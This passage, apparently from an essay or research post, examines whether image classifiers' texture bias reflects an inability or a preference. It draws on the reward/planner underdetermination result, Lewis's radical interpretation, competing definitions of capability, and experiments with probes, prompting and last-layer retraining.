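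Even calling B's texture bias a preference involves an assumption. In ordinary pictures, where the cues agree, B is right about 89% of the time, while equal weights would make it right about 92% of the time. So we could also say that B aims at the right answer but combines the cues slightly badly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the weights could belong to the reward or to the planner.

### What other information can add

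A commenter on *2-D Robustness* asked why anyone should use two axes if a policy can't be split into a planner and a reward. The reply was that the result only rules out inferring the split from behaviour without further assumptions, and that we have further information all the time. People can often tell whether someone failed through incompetence or because they wanted something different. With AI systems, researchers can try different prompts or a little further training and see what changes.

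Knowing how the planner works can also help. The engineers of the search-based robot mentioned earlier know how far ahead it can search, and they can give it more computing time without changing the reward. If it then succeeds, limited search probably caused the earlier failure. An observer who knows only the policy cannot run this experiment.

I think of this reply as compatible with the theorem, and Armstrong and Mindermann say something close to it themselves.

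They write that their result is "no reason for despair", and that people must already share assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One approach they consider promising starts with a planner that usually picks the better action, then adjusts it to fit the agent's systematic mistakes. It is still disputed how much can be inferred from such assumptions when the agent is a neural network rather than a person.

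*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) addresses an earlier, philosophical version of this problem. It imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his inner parts, and asks how these facts determine what he believes, desires and means. We have to work out his beliefs and desires together, because an action makes sense only in light of both. Lewis's constraints on the answer include the Rationalization Principle, under which Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, Karl should believe and desire roughly what we would in his place, allowing for his different evidence and upbringing.

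Charity counts strongly against the reversed pair (−p, −R), since hardly any of us would want the opposite of everything we pursue. For texture bias, though, the two principles support different goals. Rationalization favours a goal that makes the classifier's answers good ones, which is naming the texture. Charity favours the goal we would have, which is naming the shape, and so supports the inability reading. It is also unclear how far charity applies to a network, since its training has little in common with our upbringing.

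Lewis accepts that some cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief, have no single answer because no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly. Texture bias might be like this. He doesn't accept that two quite different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this his "credo", acknowledging that it is a matter of faith. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) adds that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. For a network, the corresponding evidence would come from other networks with similar designs and training.

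*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that the constraints Lewis relied on are not enough. In the decision theory he used, an agent's preferences fix only the products of probability and utility, where utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Suppose Karla could learn that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, or that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. Her preferences may not show which she thinks is more likely, because a stronger belief combined with a weaker desire can produce the same preferences. The conflict test has much the same problem, because each choice a classifier makes depends on both how well it reads a cue and how much weight it gives that cue.

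Stronger assumptions can separate belief from desire, but they fit real agents badly. One well-known theory requires Karla to have preferences about impossible acts, such as an act that has the same outcome whether or not a meteorite kills everyone. Other theories avoid this by relying on facts about her beliefs, or on preferences that her choices can't reveal. The paper concludes that existing theories either allow more than one interpretation, don't apply to ordinary agents, or need information that the interpreter can't get from the physical facts.

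Looking inside the agent can provide further information, as in an example from Armstrong and Mindermann. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge her chances by the odds, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge her chances by his confident manner. Her call fits both explanations. If we could read the program that produced the call, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, in which case she evidently wants the money. A program that estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half would point to her wanting Bob to win.

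This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a trained network have no names. If a researcher finds that some quantity inside a classifier tracks the shape of a cat, they still have to show that the network can use that quantity to give an answer.

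## Definitions of a capability

Whether a network can use an internal quantity to identify a cat by its shape depends partly on what "can" means. Shah and colleagues admit that defining a capability for a neural network is "quite challenging". At least four definitions are in use, and they lead to different conclusions about what a texture-biased classifier can do.

| A system can do a task if... | Evidence that a texture-biased classifier can recognise shape |
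|---|---|
| It succeeds when tested as it stands | It answers by shape on the test pictures |
| Someone can quickly tune it to succeed | It answers by shape after a little further training |
| It would succeed if it tried | It is right on the pictures where its answers depend on shape |
| It has the competence, whatever its performance | Something other than a missing ability explains its wrong answers |

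### Success as tested

The simplest definition is that a system can do whatever it does successfully in a test, without any adjustment. But someone still has to decide what counts as success. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, a model that writes computer programs, and measured how often at least one of k attempts passes a set of automatic checks. If the model writes n programs and c of them pass, the estimate is

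pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. The paper prints eight attempts by Codex at a function that tells whether a number is prime, and three of them are right. By the formula, Codex succeeds 38% of the time with one attempt and 98% of the time with five. Four of the five wrong programs search for divisors correctly and go wrong only because they count 1 as a prime. It isn't obvious whether we should say that Codex can write this function.

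Under this definition, the texture-biased classifier's behavior can't be described as a preference. Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 is unable to go by shape on most of the original pictures, and able to on about half of the masked, half-size ones. The definition is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on what the network might have done instead, but it also makes every refusal and every distraction count as an inability.

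The definition can also credit a system with too much. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He does it by separating the battered vases from the well-kept ones, and in this collection the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He passes the test but can't detect forgeries. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals passed its tests in much the same way.

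### Quick tuning

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording the prompt (the text that a language model receives) or training the model a little more on a small amount of data. They took the idea from the Codex paper and call their version provisional.

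They illustrate it with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant sees three features of each flight: the total cost, the number of stops, and whether any part of the flight is at night. It scores each flight by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce Alice's past choices.

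| | Cost | Stops | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own weights | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| Weights the assistant might learn | 1 | −5 | 2 |

The training data consist of two choices, each among three flights. Both times Alice took the only non-stop flight, although it flew at night and a one-stop flight was cheaper. In one list, the non-stop flight cost 7 units, a night flight with one stop cost 4, and a day flight with one stop cost 8. Alice's weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13 respectively, while the learned weights give 9, 1 and 3. Both put the non-stop flight first, so the training data fit both sets of weights. But on a new list the assistant favours expensive night flights, and in Shah and colleagues' test it books the worst flight for Alice.

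What this assistant can do depends on what counts as quick tuning, which Shah and colleagues call "a thorny question". They assume that an engineer can set the three weights directly. With weights of [1, 0, 0], the assistant picks the most expensive flight, so it is capable of that. It isn't capable of picking the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature for them. Two trips could have the same price and one stop each, but one flies both legs at night while the other flies one at night and one by day. The assistant's three features are the same for both trips, so they get the same score whatever the weights.

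The definition also distinguishes two cases in which the toy classifier with a shape cue *s* and a texture cue *t* ignores shape. If w_s is 0 but the classifier still computes *s*, changing that one number makes it classify by shape, so it had the capability but gave shape no weight. If it never computes *s*, changing w_s does nothing. The definition also separates models A and C in the noisy version, which behave identically on every input. An engineer who removes the noise that C adds to its own shape reading gets a good shape recogniser, while A has no such noise to remove. Quick tuning can tell A from C because its result depends on how nearby versions of a model behave as well as on the model's own behaviour. The theorem about planners and rewards doesn't cover the behaviour of nearby versions.

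In the flight example, though, people chose the features by hand and training set only the weights, so training could get the goal wrong but not the capabilities. The example shows how a goal can be underdetermined when the capabilities are already fixed. It can't show that training would determine the capabilities of a deep network, which learns its features and weights together.

### Goals as capabilities without the tuning

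Shah and colleagues pair this with a definition of a goal. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal to do some task in a given setting if we can view the behaviour as doing the task well there, without any further tuning. The model doesn't need to desire the goal or represent it internally. They point out that the goals a model's behaviour is consistent with are then exactly the capabilities it exhibits without further tuning.

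So goals are a subset of capabilities, and what separates them from the rest is an amount of tuning. We could write it as a ratio:

r = effort to tune the model to the task / effort to learn the task from scratch

A task with r = 0 is one of the model's goals. A task with a small r is a capability that the model isn't currently showing, and a task with r near 1 is one it can't do. Whether texture bias is an inability or a preference then depends on how large r is for naming objects by shape.

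On these definitions, a model can't pursue a goal badly, because a model that does a task poorly doesn't have that task as a goal. This rules out the classifier in the earlier table of planners and rewards that aims at shape but reads shape poorly. It also departs from the ordinary meaning of "goal", since we often say that people want something and are bad at getting it.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, every model also has a great many goals. The flight assistant's behaviour fits weights of [0.999, −5, 2] just as well as [1, −5, 2]. This ambiguity is harmless, but a chess program that plays well also makes legal moves, so making legal moves is among its goals too. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit at once. When they choose examples, they also require a "non-trivial task" on which the model does nearly as well as possible, though this isn't part of the definition.

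The most important consequence of these definitions for the asymmetry claim is that capabilities vary less than goals between similar models. Suppose two classifiers differ only in a single number, which determines whether they classify by shape or by texture when the two conflict. An engineer can turn either one into the other with almost no tuning, so any task that one can do after a little tuning, the other can too. Their capabilities are nearly the same, but their goals differ. More generally, if turning one model into another takes an amount d of tuning, then any task the second can do after an amount b of tuning, the first can do after at most b + d. This follows from the definitions alone, before anyone looks at a training set, so someone who uses them to argue for the asymmetry claim gets part of the conclusion from the wording. The rest depends on how often training produces models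 that take a lot of tuning to turn into one another, which only experiments can show.

### Image shortcuts read as goals

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues apply their terms to image classifiers that learned shortcuts:

| Classifier | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers |
| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Detect smiles |
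| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow |

The lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. For the wolf classifier, researchers ran an experiment in which they deliberately used only pictures of wolves with snow in them, and the classifier labeled any picture with snow in it "wolf". The faces come from a controversial attempt to predict criminality, which Shah and colleagues do not endorse. Its critics suggested that the people in the non-criminal group were smiling.

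The table lists the same capability for all four classifiers, "image feature detection", which is much weaker than the capability the definition requires. Shah and colleagues say that a model misgeneralizes its goal only if it is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and that otherwise the failure is one of capability. They added this condition to the earlier account by Langosco and colleagues. To apply it to the lesion classifier, we would need to know whether a little tuning would make the classifier detect tumours without rulers. A network that detects edges and colours might have to repeat nearly all of its training to do that. The table doesn't show how much tuning would be needed, and the text includes only the claim that one "can interpret" the cases as misgeneralized goals.

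Texture bias meets the conditions only in part. If it were added as a fifth row, the intended goal would be naming the object by its shape, and the misgeneralized goal would be naming the texture. The classifier's behaviour on the cue-conflict pictures clearly doesn't fit the intended goal. But it also has to fit some other goal well, and Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 named the texture on only about half of the original pictures. That is far above chance with 16 categories, but far from doing nearly as well as possible.

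The remaining condition is that a little tuning would make the classifier classify those same pictures by shape. Masking the background doesn't test this, because it changes the pictures rather than the model. Testing it requires retraining experiments, and until someone has done them we can't say whether texture bias belongs in the table.

### What it would take for a model to try

In a long-standing philosophical analysis of ability, a person can do something when they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do X.

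Under one definition, a model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. This definition doesn't assume that the model has intentions. The behavioural test is whether the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter to X.

Suppose a language model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had told the model to output 57 whatever the question, and it did so, it would still give the right sum. But changing 23 to 24 would make no difference, so the model would not be trying to add. A model that adds badly can still pass this test, since its wrong answers may depend only on the numbers.

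To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin ask it many questions under various conditions and discard the outputs that fail the test for trying. They conclude that the model has the capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs. They warn that the evidence is weaker when very few outputs remain. The conditions include the prompt and the procedure that turns the network's scores into an answer, both of which they treat as outside the model. That procedure also matters for image classifiers, since the networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape more often when they had fewer classes to choose from.

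When the task is to name an object by its shape, changing the cat's outline to a dog's matters, and changing its elephant skin to a texture of bottles doesn't. A texture-biased classifier usually fails both parts of the test on cue-conflict pictures, because its answer follows the skin and ignores the outline. We therefore exclude those answers, so they don't count against its ability to recognise shape. This fits the preference reading.

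But a classifier that can't detect shape also fails both parts. Its answers can't depend on shape, so we discard all of them as well and have nothing left to judge. The behavioural test gives the same result for a network that ignores shape and one that can't detect it. We can use it to identify a system that tries and fails only if the system detects the relevant feature and then mishandles it, for example by calling every cat shape "dog" and every dog shape "cat". Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour doesn't settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model to find out.

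Whether a model has a capability also depends on how we describe the task. Harding and Sharadin allow only changes to the input that the model could meet where it will be used. If it will be used on ordinary photographs, the test can leave out pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The classifier's answer changes when a dog replaces the cat and stays the same for another picture of a cat, so it counts as trying to recognise cats, and it mostly succeeds. By this standard, texture bias is not an inability as long as the pictures stay ordinary. The same applies to Kevin if he works for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. Harding and Sharadin would say that he has an ability specific to that job but lacks the general one.

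### Competence and performance

Linguists and cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. Kevin might know his vases and still get them wrong in a dark room. Harding and Sharadin want any account of capabilities to respect this distinction. So do Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, which brings together the terms and methods evaluators already use. It repeats the conditional definition and adds that a failure in performance doesn't imply that the competence is missing. It also recommends reporting the test conditions, including the settings, available tools and limits on output length, separately from the system. A reader can then judge whether something other than a missing ability explains a poor score.

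The distinction works well when the obstacle, such as bad lighting, is outside the system. The textured background in the original cue-conflict pictures may be such an obstacle. If so, the masked pictures revealed a competence the system already had.

The distinction between competence and performance is harder to apply inside a network. Suppose a classifier detects a cat's outline well but gives it little weight. Both the detector and the weight are stored in the classifier's parameters, so we can't treat the detector as internal competence and the weight as an external obstacle. Harding and Sharadin face the same issue with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models towards answers that people prefer. They argue that for most tasks this training changes how often a model tries the task but not how well it would do if it tried, so a model trained not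 to produce hate speech is still capable of it. But the training changes parameters, so to call the result a change in performance, we must already have decided that some parameters hold the ability and others only direct it. That is the boundary we are trying to define, so we can't use the distinction between competence and performance to draw it.

### What tuning reveals and what it teaches

Of the four definitions, quick tuning comes closest to giving a measurement, but it has no threshold for "quickly". Suppose teaching shape recognition from scratch takes a million labelled pictures. Most people would say the texture-biased classifier could already recognise shapes if it needed 100 more pictures to go by shape, but not if it needed 500,000. At 20,000 they might disagree, and the definition doesn't settle the question. The number of pictures needed also depends on the training method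 and on how well someone chooses the pictures, neither of which is a property of the classifier.

Without a threshold for r, this definition makes the boundary between what a system can and can't do a matter of degree. The definition is still usable because we can compare values of r, just as we can compare heights without saying exactly when someone becomes tall. The only sharp line is at r = 0, between what a model does now and what it could quickly be made to do, and even that depends on how well the model must perform a task to count as doing it.

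A more serious problem is that tuning may teach the ability it was meant to reveal. A Spanish speaker can learn Portuguese much faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, but that doesn't mean the Spanish speaker could already speak Portuguese. Likewise, a classifier that detects fur and short edges might quickly learn to recognise whole shapes by building on those features. A small r could mean that the ability was present but unused, or only that the network had something close to it. A large network with broad training has learned something useful for almost every task, so this definition could count it as capable of many tasks it has never done.

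Harding and Sharadin avoid part of this problem by treating the tuned network as a new model. They see no difference in kind between tuning a network and training one, so the original can't necessarily do what the tuned network can. They accept tuning that takes little computing power as indirect evidence about the original, and suggest that the amount of computing power needed might measure how difficult an ability is to bring out. It seems better to me to treat tuning as evidence for a capability than as the definition of one, though we then still need to define the capability some other way.

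### Whether the definitions run in a circle

The conditional analysis explains capability in terms of trying, which looks a lot like having a goal, and Shah and colleagues explain goals in terms of capability. Combining the two gives an absurd result. Suppose a model can do X if it would succeed at X were X its goal, and X is its goal if it already does X well. Then a model can do X if it would succeed at X were it already doing X well. This condition holds for every model and every task, so the combined definition would count every classifier as able to recognise shapes.

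Each paper's account avoids circularity on its own. Shah and colleagues define capability by tuning and don't mention trying. Harding and Sharadin test for trying by checking what the output depends on, and a model can pass this test without succeeding at the task. Circularity arises only when someone takes the definition of capability from one paper and the definition of goals from the other. That could easily happen in a dispute about the asymmetry claim, because the same person needs both terms.

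The conditional analysis also has problems, which philosophers found long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2024) describes a lift whose buttons for the second and third floors have crossed wires. If Susie tries to go to the second floor, she ends up on the third, yet she can get to the second by pressing the button for the third. Trying can also make someone fail. Most people can breathe normally for five minutes, but not if they concentrate on doing it.

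In other cases the person can't try at all. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt gets a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce hate speech.

One reply, which Mandelkern and others developed from an older idea, is that a person can do X if some action is available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do X. Susie has such an action, because she can press the other button. Harding and Sharadin could adopt this reply for language models, and suggest that an action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. The perfectly trained model then lacks the ability, which matches intuition. But by the same reasoning, if a classifier always follows texture and has no chance of answering by shape, then answering by shape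 isn't available to it, however well some part of it detects outlines. A strong enough preference for texture would therefore count as an inability to go by shape. On the quick tuning definition, the same classifier would be capable of recognising shape if training on a few more pictures were enough to change its answers.

Mandelkern's treatment of things that can't try suggests a way to connect the two definitions. We say that a lift can carry three thousand pounds, although lifts don't try to do anything. He argues that the sentence is about what happens if some unnamed person tries to make the lift carry that much. Similarly, a classifier can recognise shapes if an engineer who tried to make it do so would succeed. This is very close to quick tuning. It also removes the risk of circularity, because the goal is the engineer's, so we can define the capability without knowing what the classifier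 aims at.

The definition must still specify which actions the engineer may take. Mandelkern discusses a similar difficulty. Jim faces ten buttons, one of which switches on the autopilot, and he doesn't know which. If the available action is to press some button, there is a one in ten chance that he can switch it on, but if pressing button seven counts as an action in its own right, and seven is the right button, he certainly can. An engineer with a large network has the same problem with billions of parameters. Some setting of them would very probably make the network recognise shapes, so if setting them to exactly those values is an available action, almost every large network can do almost anything. Shah and colleagues allow exactly this action for the flight assistant, which is harmless there because the assistant has only three weights and an engineer can see what each one means. For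 a real network, the engineer has to find the values by training, and the number of examples needed measures how much of the ability was there at the start.

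## What networks encode, and what retraining or prompting brings out

Researchers have tried to find out how much shape recognition a texture-biased network already has. One method only reads the network's internal activations. Others change the instructions it receives, its last layer, or all of its parameters. If a small change makes the network classify images by shape, it is more plausible that the network already had the ability but wasn't using it.

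### Reading shape from the activations

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for information about shape in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They defined shape as an object's silhouette, without the inner contours.

Their first method estimates how many neurons encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs in several textures and compared them in pairs. Two versions of the same photograph in different textures share only their shape, while two different photographs in the same texture share only their texture. If a neuron's responses to the two pictures correlate across many same-shape pairs, the neuron carries information about shape. They estimated from these correlations that 349 of the 2,048 neurons at the end of the network's last stage encode shape and 692 encode texture.

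The figure of 349 is hard to interpret on its own, because Islam and colleagues also found 276 neurons for shape in BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and so can't take in an object's whole outline. Differences between networks are more informative. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, in which a program had replaced the original textures, had 536 neurons for shape and 477 for texture.

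The second method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. Islam and colleagues fixed the network's parameters and trained a three-layer probe to mark the pixels that belong to an object, which gives its silhouette. They trained another probe to also predict each pixel's category. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

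| ResNet-50 | Silhouette | Category of each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then fixed | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained on this task together with the probe | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The ImageNet network does almost as well on silhouettes as a network trained for the task, although nobody trained it to outline anything. It also learns this early. After 10 of 90 passes through the training pictures, its silhouette score had reached 97% of its final value and its category score 88%. The 97% slightly overstates the early learning, because a network with random parameters already gets part of the silhouette score. If that part is 58 points, as in the table, the first 10 passes supplied about 89% of what training added.

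With simpler, one-layer probes, the silhouette score was 59.6 at the third of the network's five stages and about 71 at the fourth and fifth, while the category score rose from 10.9 to 33.9 to 50.9. So the outline can be decoded at an earlier stage than the object's category can be, and a network needs more than an outline to identify a cat by its shape.

Islam and colleagues then tested the probes on stylised pictures, where texture doesn't help. The ImageNet network's scores fell to 45.7 for silhouettes and 8.5 for categories, compared with 60.3 and 26.4 for the network trained on stylised pictures. They conclude that a network can encode an object's silhouette without encoding which category its pixels belong to. But the probes had learned from ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture indicate the same category, so they could have learned to use either cue. The activations may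 have contained shape information that the probes didn't use because they relied on texture.

A probe can also learn to compute a feature itself instead of finding it in the network. Increasing the probe from one layer to three raised the silhouette score by about ten points for both the ImageNet network and the one with random parameters, so some of the performance came from the probe. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network's own labels depend on it.

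### Which of two cues a network keeps

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures in which they controlled how well shape, texture and colour each predicted the label. They trained networks on pictures where two of these cues predicted the label perfectly, then used linear probes to test how easily each cue could be read from the networks. One cue was always much easier to read than the other, with colour easier than shape and shape easier than texture. The cues ranked in the same order in untrained networks. The less readable cue was sometimes harder to read after training than before.

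Shape outweighed texture here, although both architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, are biased toward texture when trained on ImageNet. This is more evidence that texture bias comes partly from the training images.

Hermann and Lampinen also ran an experiment with strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures, which gives the clearest example of a missing ability. Half of each string contained an easy cue that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard cue that requires combining digits nonlinearly. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy cue matched it 80% of the time, a small network relied on the easy cue, although the hard one would have made it more accurate. Probes could reliably recover the hard cue only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better. Probes could still recover individual digits with about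 80% accuracy, so the network had kept information about the digits that make up the hard cue but had not combined them.

This is difficult to reconcile with the asymmetry claim, because the training data rewarded the hard cue more and the network still didn't learn it. But the network was small and trained on only 256 examples, and larger networks may behave differently.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) suggests how a network can come to rely on an easy but misleading cue early in training. In a simplified mathematical model, if the misleading cue is strong and common enough compared with the intended one, the part of the network that computes the misleading cue learns faster at first. During this period, the network fits its answers to that cue and tends to ignore the intended one.

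### Asking for shape

Unlike an ordinary image classifier, a vision-language model takes instructions. Its vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, which its language model receives along with the user's text. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original cue-conflict pictures and asked which of the 16 categories fitted best. With this neutral question, the models' shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%.

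Gavrikov and colleagues then asked specifically for the shape or the texture, and used a language model to search for prompts that pushed the answers further each way. Changing only the prompt moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, while the share of pictures it answered by either cue hardly changed. This means a net shift of about a quarter of those answers from one cue to the other, with the same parameters and pictures. The model can evidently use both cues for the pictures where its answer switched.

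The choice between shape and texture seems to happen in the language model. The complete models often disagreed with their own encoders used alone, in both directions, which suggests that the encoders pass on both cues. But in the few models where the researchers could measure confidence, the language model assigned nearly all its confidence to one answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape category and the texture category for only 17.7% of the pictures. If the other cue had still influenced the output, its category should have come second more often.

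The steering had limits. Prompts usually moved answers towards texture more easily than towards shape, and a larger language model was no easier to steer. Gavrikov and colleagues also searched for prompts on the same pictures they used for the test, to show that such prompts exist. But weak steering doesn't prove that a model can't use the other cue. They point out that people told to ignore shape in the original control experiment still had a shape bias of about 70%.

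A prompt may also change the task without changing the preference. A model that names the texture when asked for it may have the same aim as when it is asked the neutral question, which is to answer the question. Prompting is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than of what it prefers, and answers to the neutral question are more relevant to preference.

A more direct method is to edit the model's internal representation of the picture. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "red" might appear in green ink. The models favoured the word over the ink colour. Pushing the representation towards the word consistently reversed a model's choice, but pushing it towards the ink colour was less effective. This kind of edit shows that the representation affects the output, which a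 probe does not. The paper attributes the bias to the model representing the word more strongly than the colour. If so, the preference comes from how well the model encodes each cue, and is therefore hard to separate from ability.

### Retraining the last layer

For each class, the last layer of a ResNet-50 computes a weighted sum of 2,048 features, much as the toy model does with *s* and *t*. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace only this layer and train the new one on pictures in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label.

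One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong kind of background. After ordinary training, a network's accuracy was 74.9% on its worst combination of bird and background. A new last layer, trained on a small set with equal numbers of each combination, raised this to 92.9%, though average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. A leading method that trains the whole network and requires a background label for every training picture reached 91.4%. So in this case retraining the earlier layers seems to add nothing.

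The network could also recognise the birds before any retraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed all 240 exceptions from the training pictures, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only 38.4%. But the same network scored 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The original network evidently detected the bird but gave the background more weight. However, its starting parameters had been trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to tell birds apart there.

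To rule this out, they trained other networks from random parameters on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% on the hardest combination. A new last layer could still distinguish coats from dresses, or 7s from 9s, with high accuracy. It did badly on cars and trucks unless the digit had disagreed with the label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

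A control experiment in the appendix makes these results harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the 0s and 1s, then gave it a new last layer for the harder half. It distinguished coats from dresses 92.1% of the time, about as well as the network whose training images had included coats and dresses throughout. Training on 0s and 1s had given it a useful start on this task, but not the ability itself. For 7s and 9s, the network whose training images included them reached 99%, compared with about 92% for the network trained only on 0s and 1s, so the former had learned something about 7s and 9s that it wasn't using.

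In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why a new last layer sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the second set of data. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the procedure itself favours more robust solutions. A new last layer helped a lot when the second set had a more even mix of groups than the first, but didn't help when the mix was the same. This suggests that the second set mainly provides evidence about which cue to trust. That fits the preference reading, provided the network had already learned both cues, which Hill and colleagues say the method depends on.

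A new last layer has a much smaller effect on texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on 1.2 million stylised pictures, using features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Once they had computed the features, training took minutes on a single graphics processor, but it used about as many pictures as ImageNet contains.

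### Retraining the whole network

The stylised pictures come from Geirhos and colleagues, who repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinarily trained network.

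Testing each network on the other's kind of pictures gives some evidence that the ordinary network was unable to classify objects by shape alone. The network trained on stylised pictures put the right class among its top five answers for 82.6% of ordinary pictures, while the ordinary network did so for only 16.4% of stylised ones. The ordinary network may not have learned enough about shape to recognise objects without their usual textures, although the unfamiliar painted textures may also have caused errors.

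The 81% is evidence that this architecture can learn to rely on shape. It doesn't show that the ImageNet network had an unused ability to do so, because the training started again from random parameters. Doshi and colleagues found that such training helped little on their anagrams. They also found that it raised networks' shape bias about as much as masking the background did for ordinary networks, so learning to discount the background texture could explain much of the rise.

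Two networks with the same shape bias may also differ in what they have learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on both collections and then a little more on ordinary ImageNet. It located objects better than an ordinary network, scoring 75.1 against 70.7 on a detection benchmark. But Kirichenko and colleagues measured its shape bias at 20.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's. They infer that it had better shape features but a last layer that gave more weight to texture. Islam and colleagues' results only weakly support this. They found slightly more shape neurons in this network than in the ordinary one, 376 against 349, but their probe recovered silhouettes from it slightly less well.

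The extra training on ordinary pictures probably helped to restore that network's texture bias, but such training doesn't always have that effect. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), networks that learned from line drawings first and colour images afterwards still relied on shape much more than networks trained only on natural images. In *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues randomly switched off parts of a network during training, most often where a patch of the picture resembled its surroundings, as texture usually does. They then stopped doing this, trained the network a little more on ordinary pictures, and report that it was still biased towards shape.

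### Whether the scale of cost has a gap

The table orders these interventions by the resources they require. The prompting result comes from a vision-language model. The other results are for a ResNet-50 and come from a single comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. Before any intervention, the ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% and an accuracy of 76.0%.

| Intervention | Training needed | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
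|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | 49% to 72% | Not applicable |
| New last layer, stylised and ordinary pictures | About 2 million weights | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| New last layer, stylised pictures only | About 2 million weights | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network, stylised and ordinary pictures | All weights, from scratch | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network, stylised pictures only | All weights, from scratch | 81.4% | 60.3% |

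Training a new last layer takes far less computation than training a whole network, because the existing network has to process each picture only once. Training a whole network can take hundreds of passes through the pictures. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) used 300 passes through 1.28 million pictures, and that training could produce an extreme bias towards shape or texture, depending on how the researchers altered the pictures.

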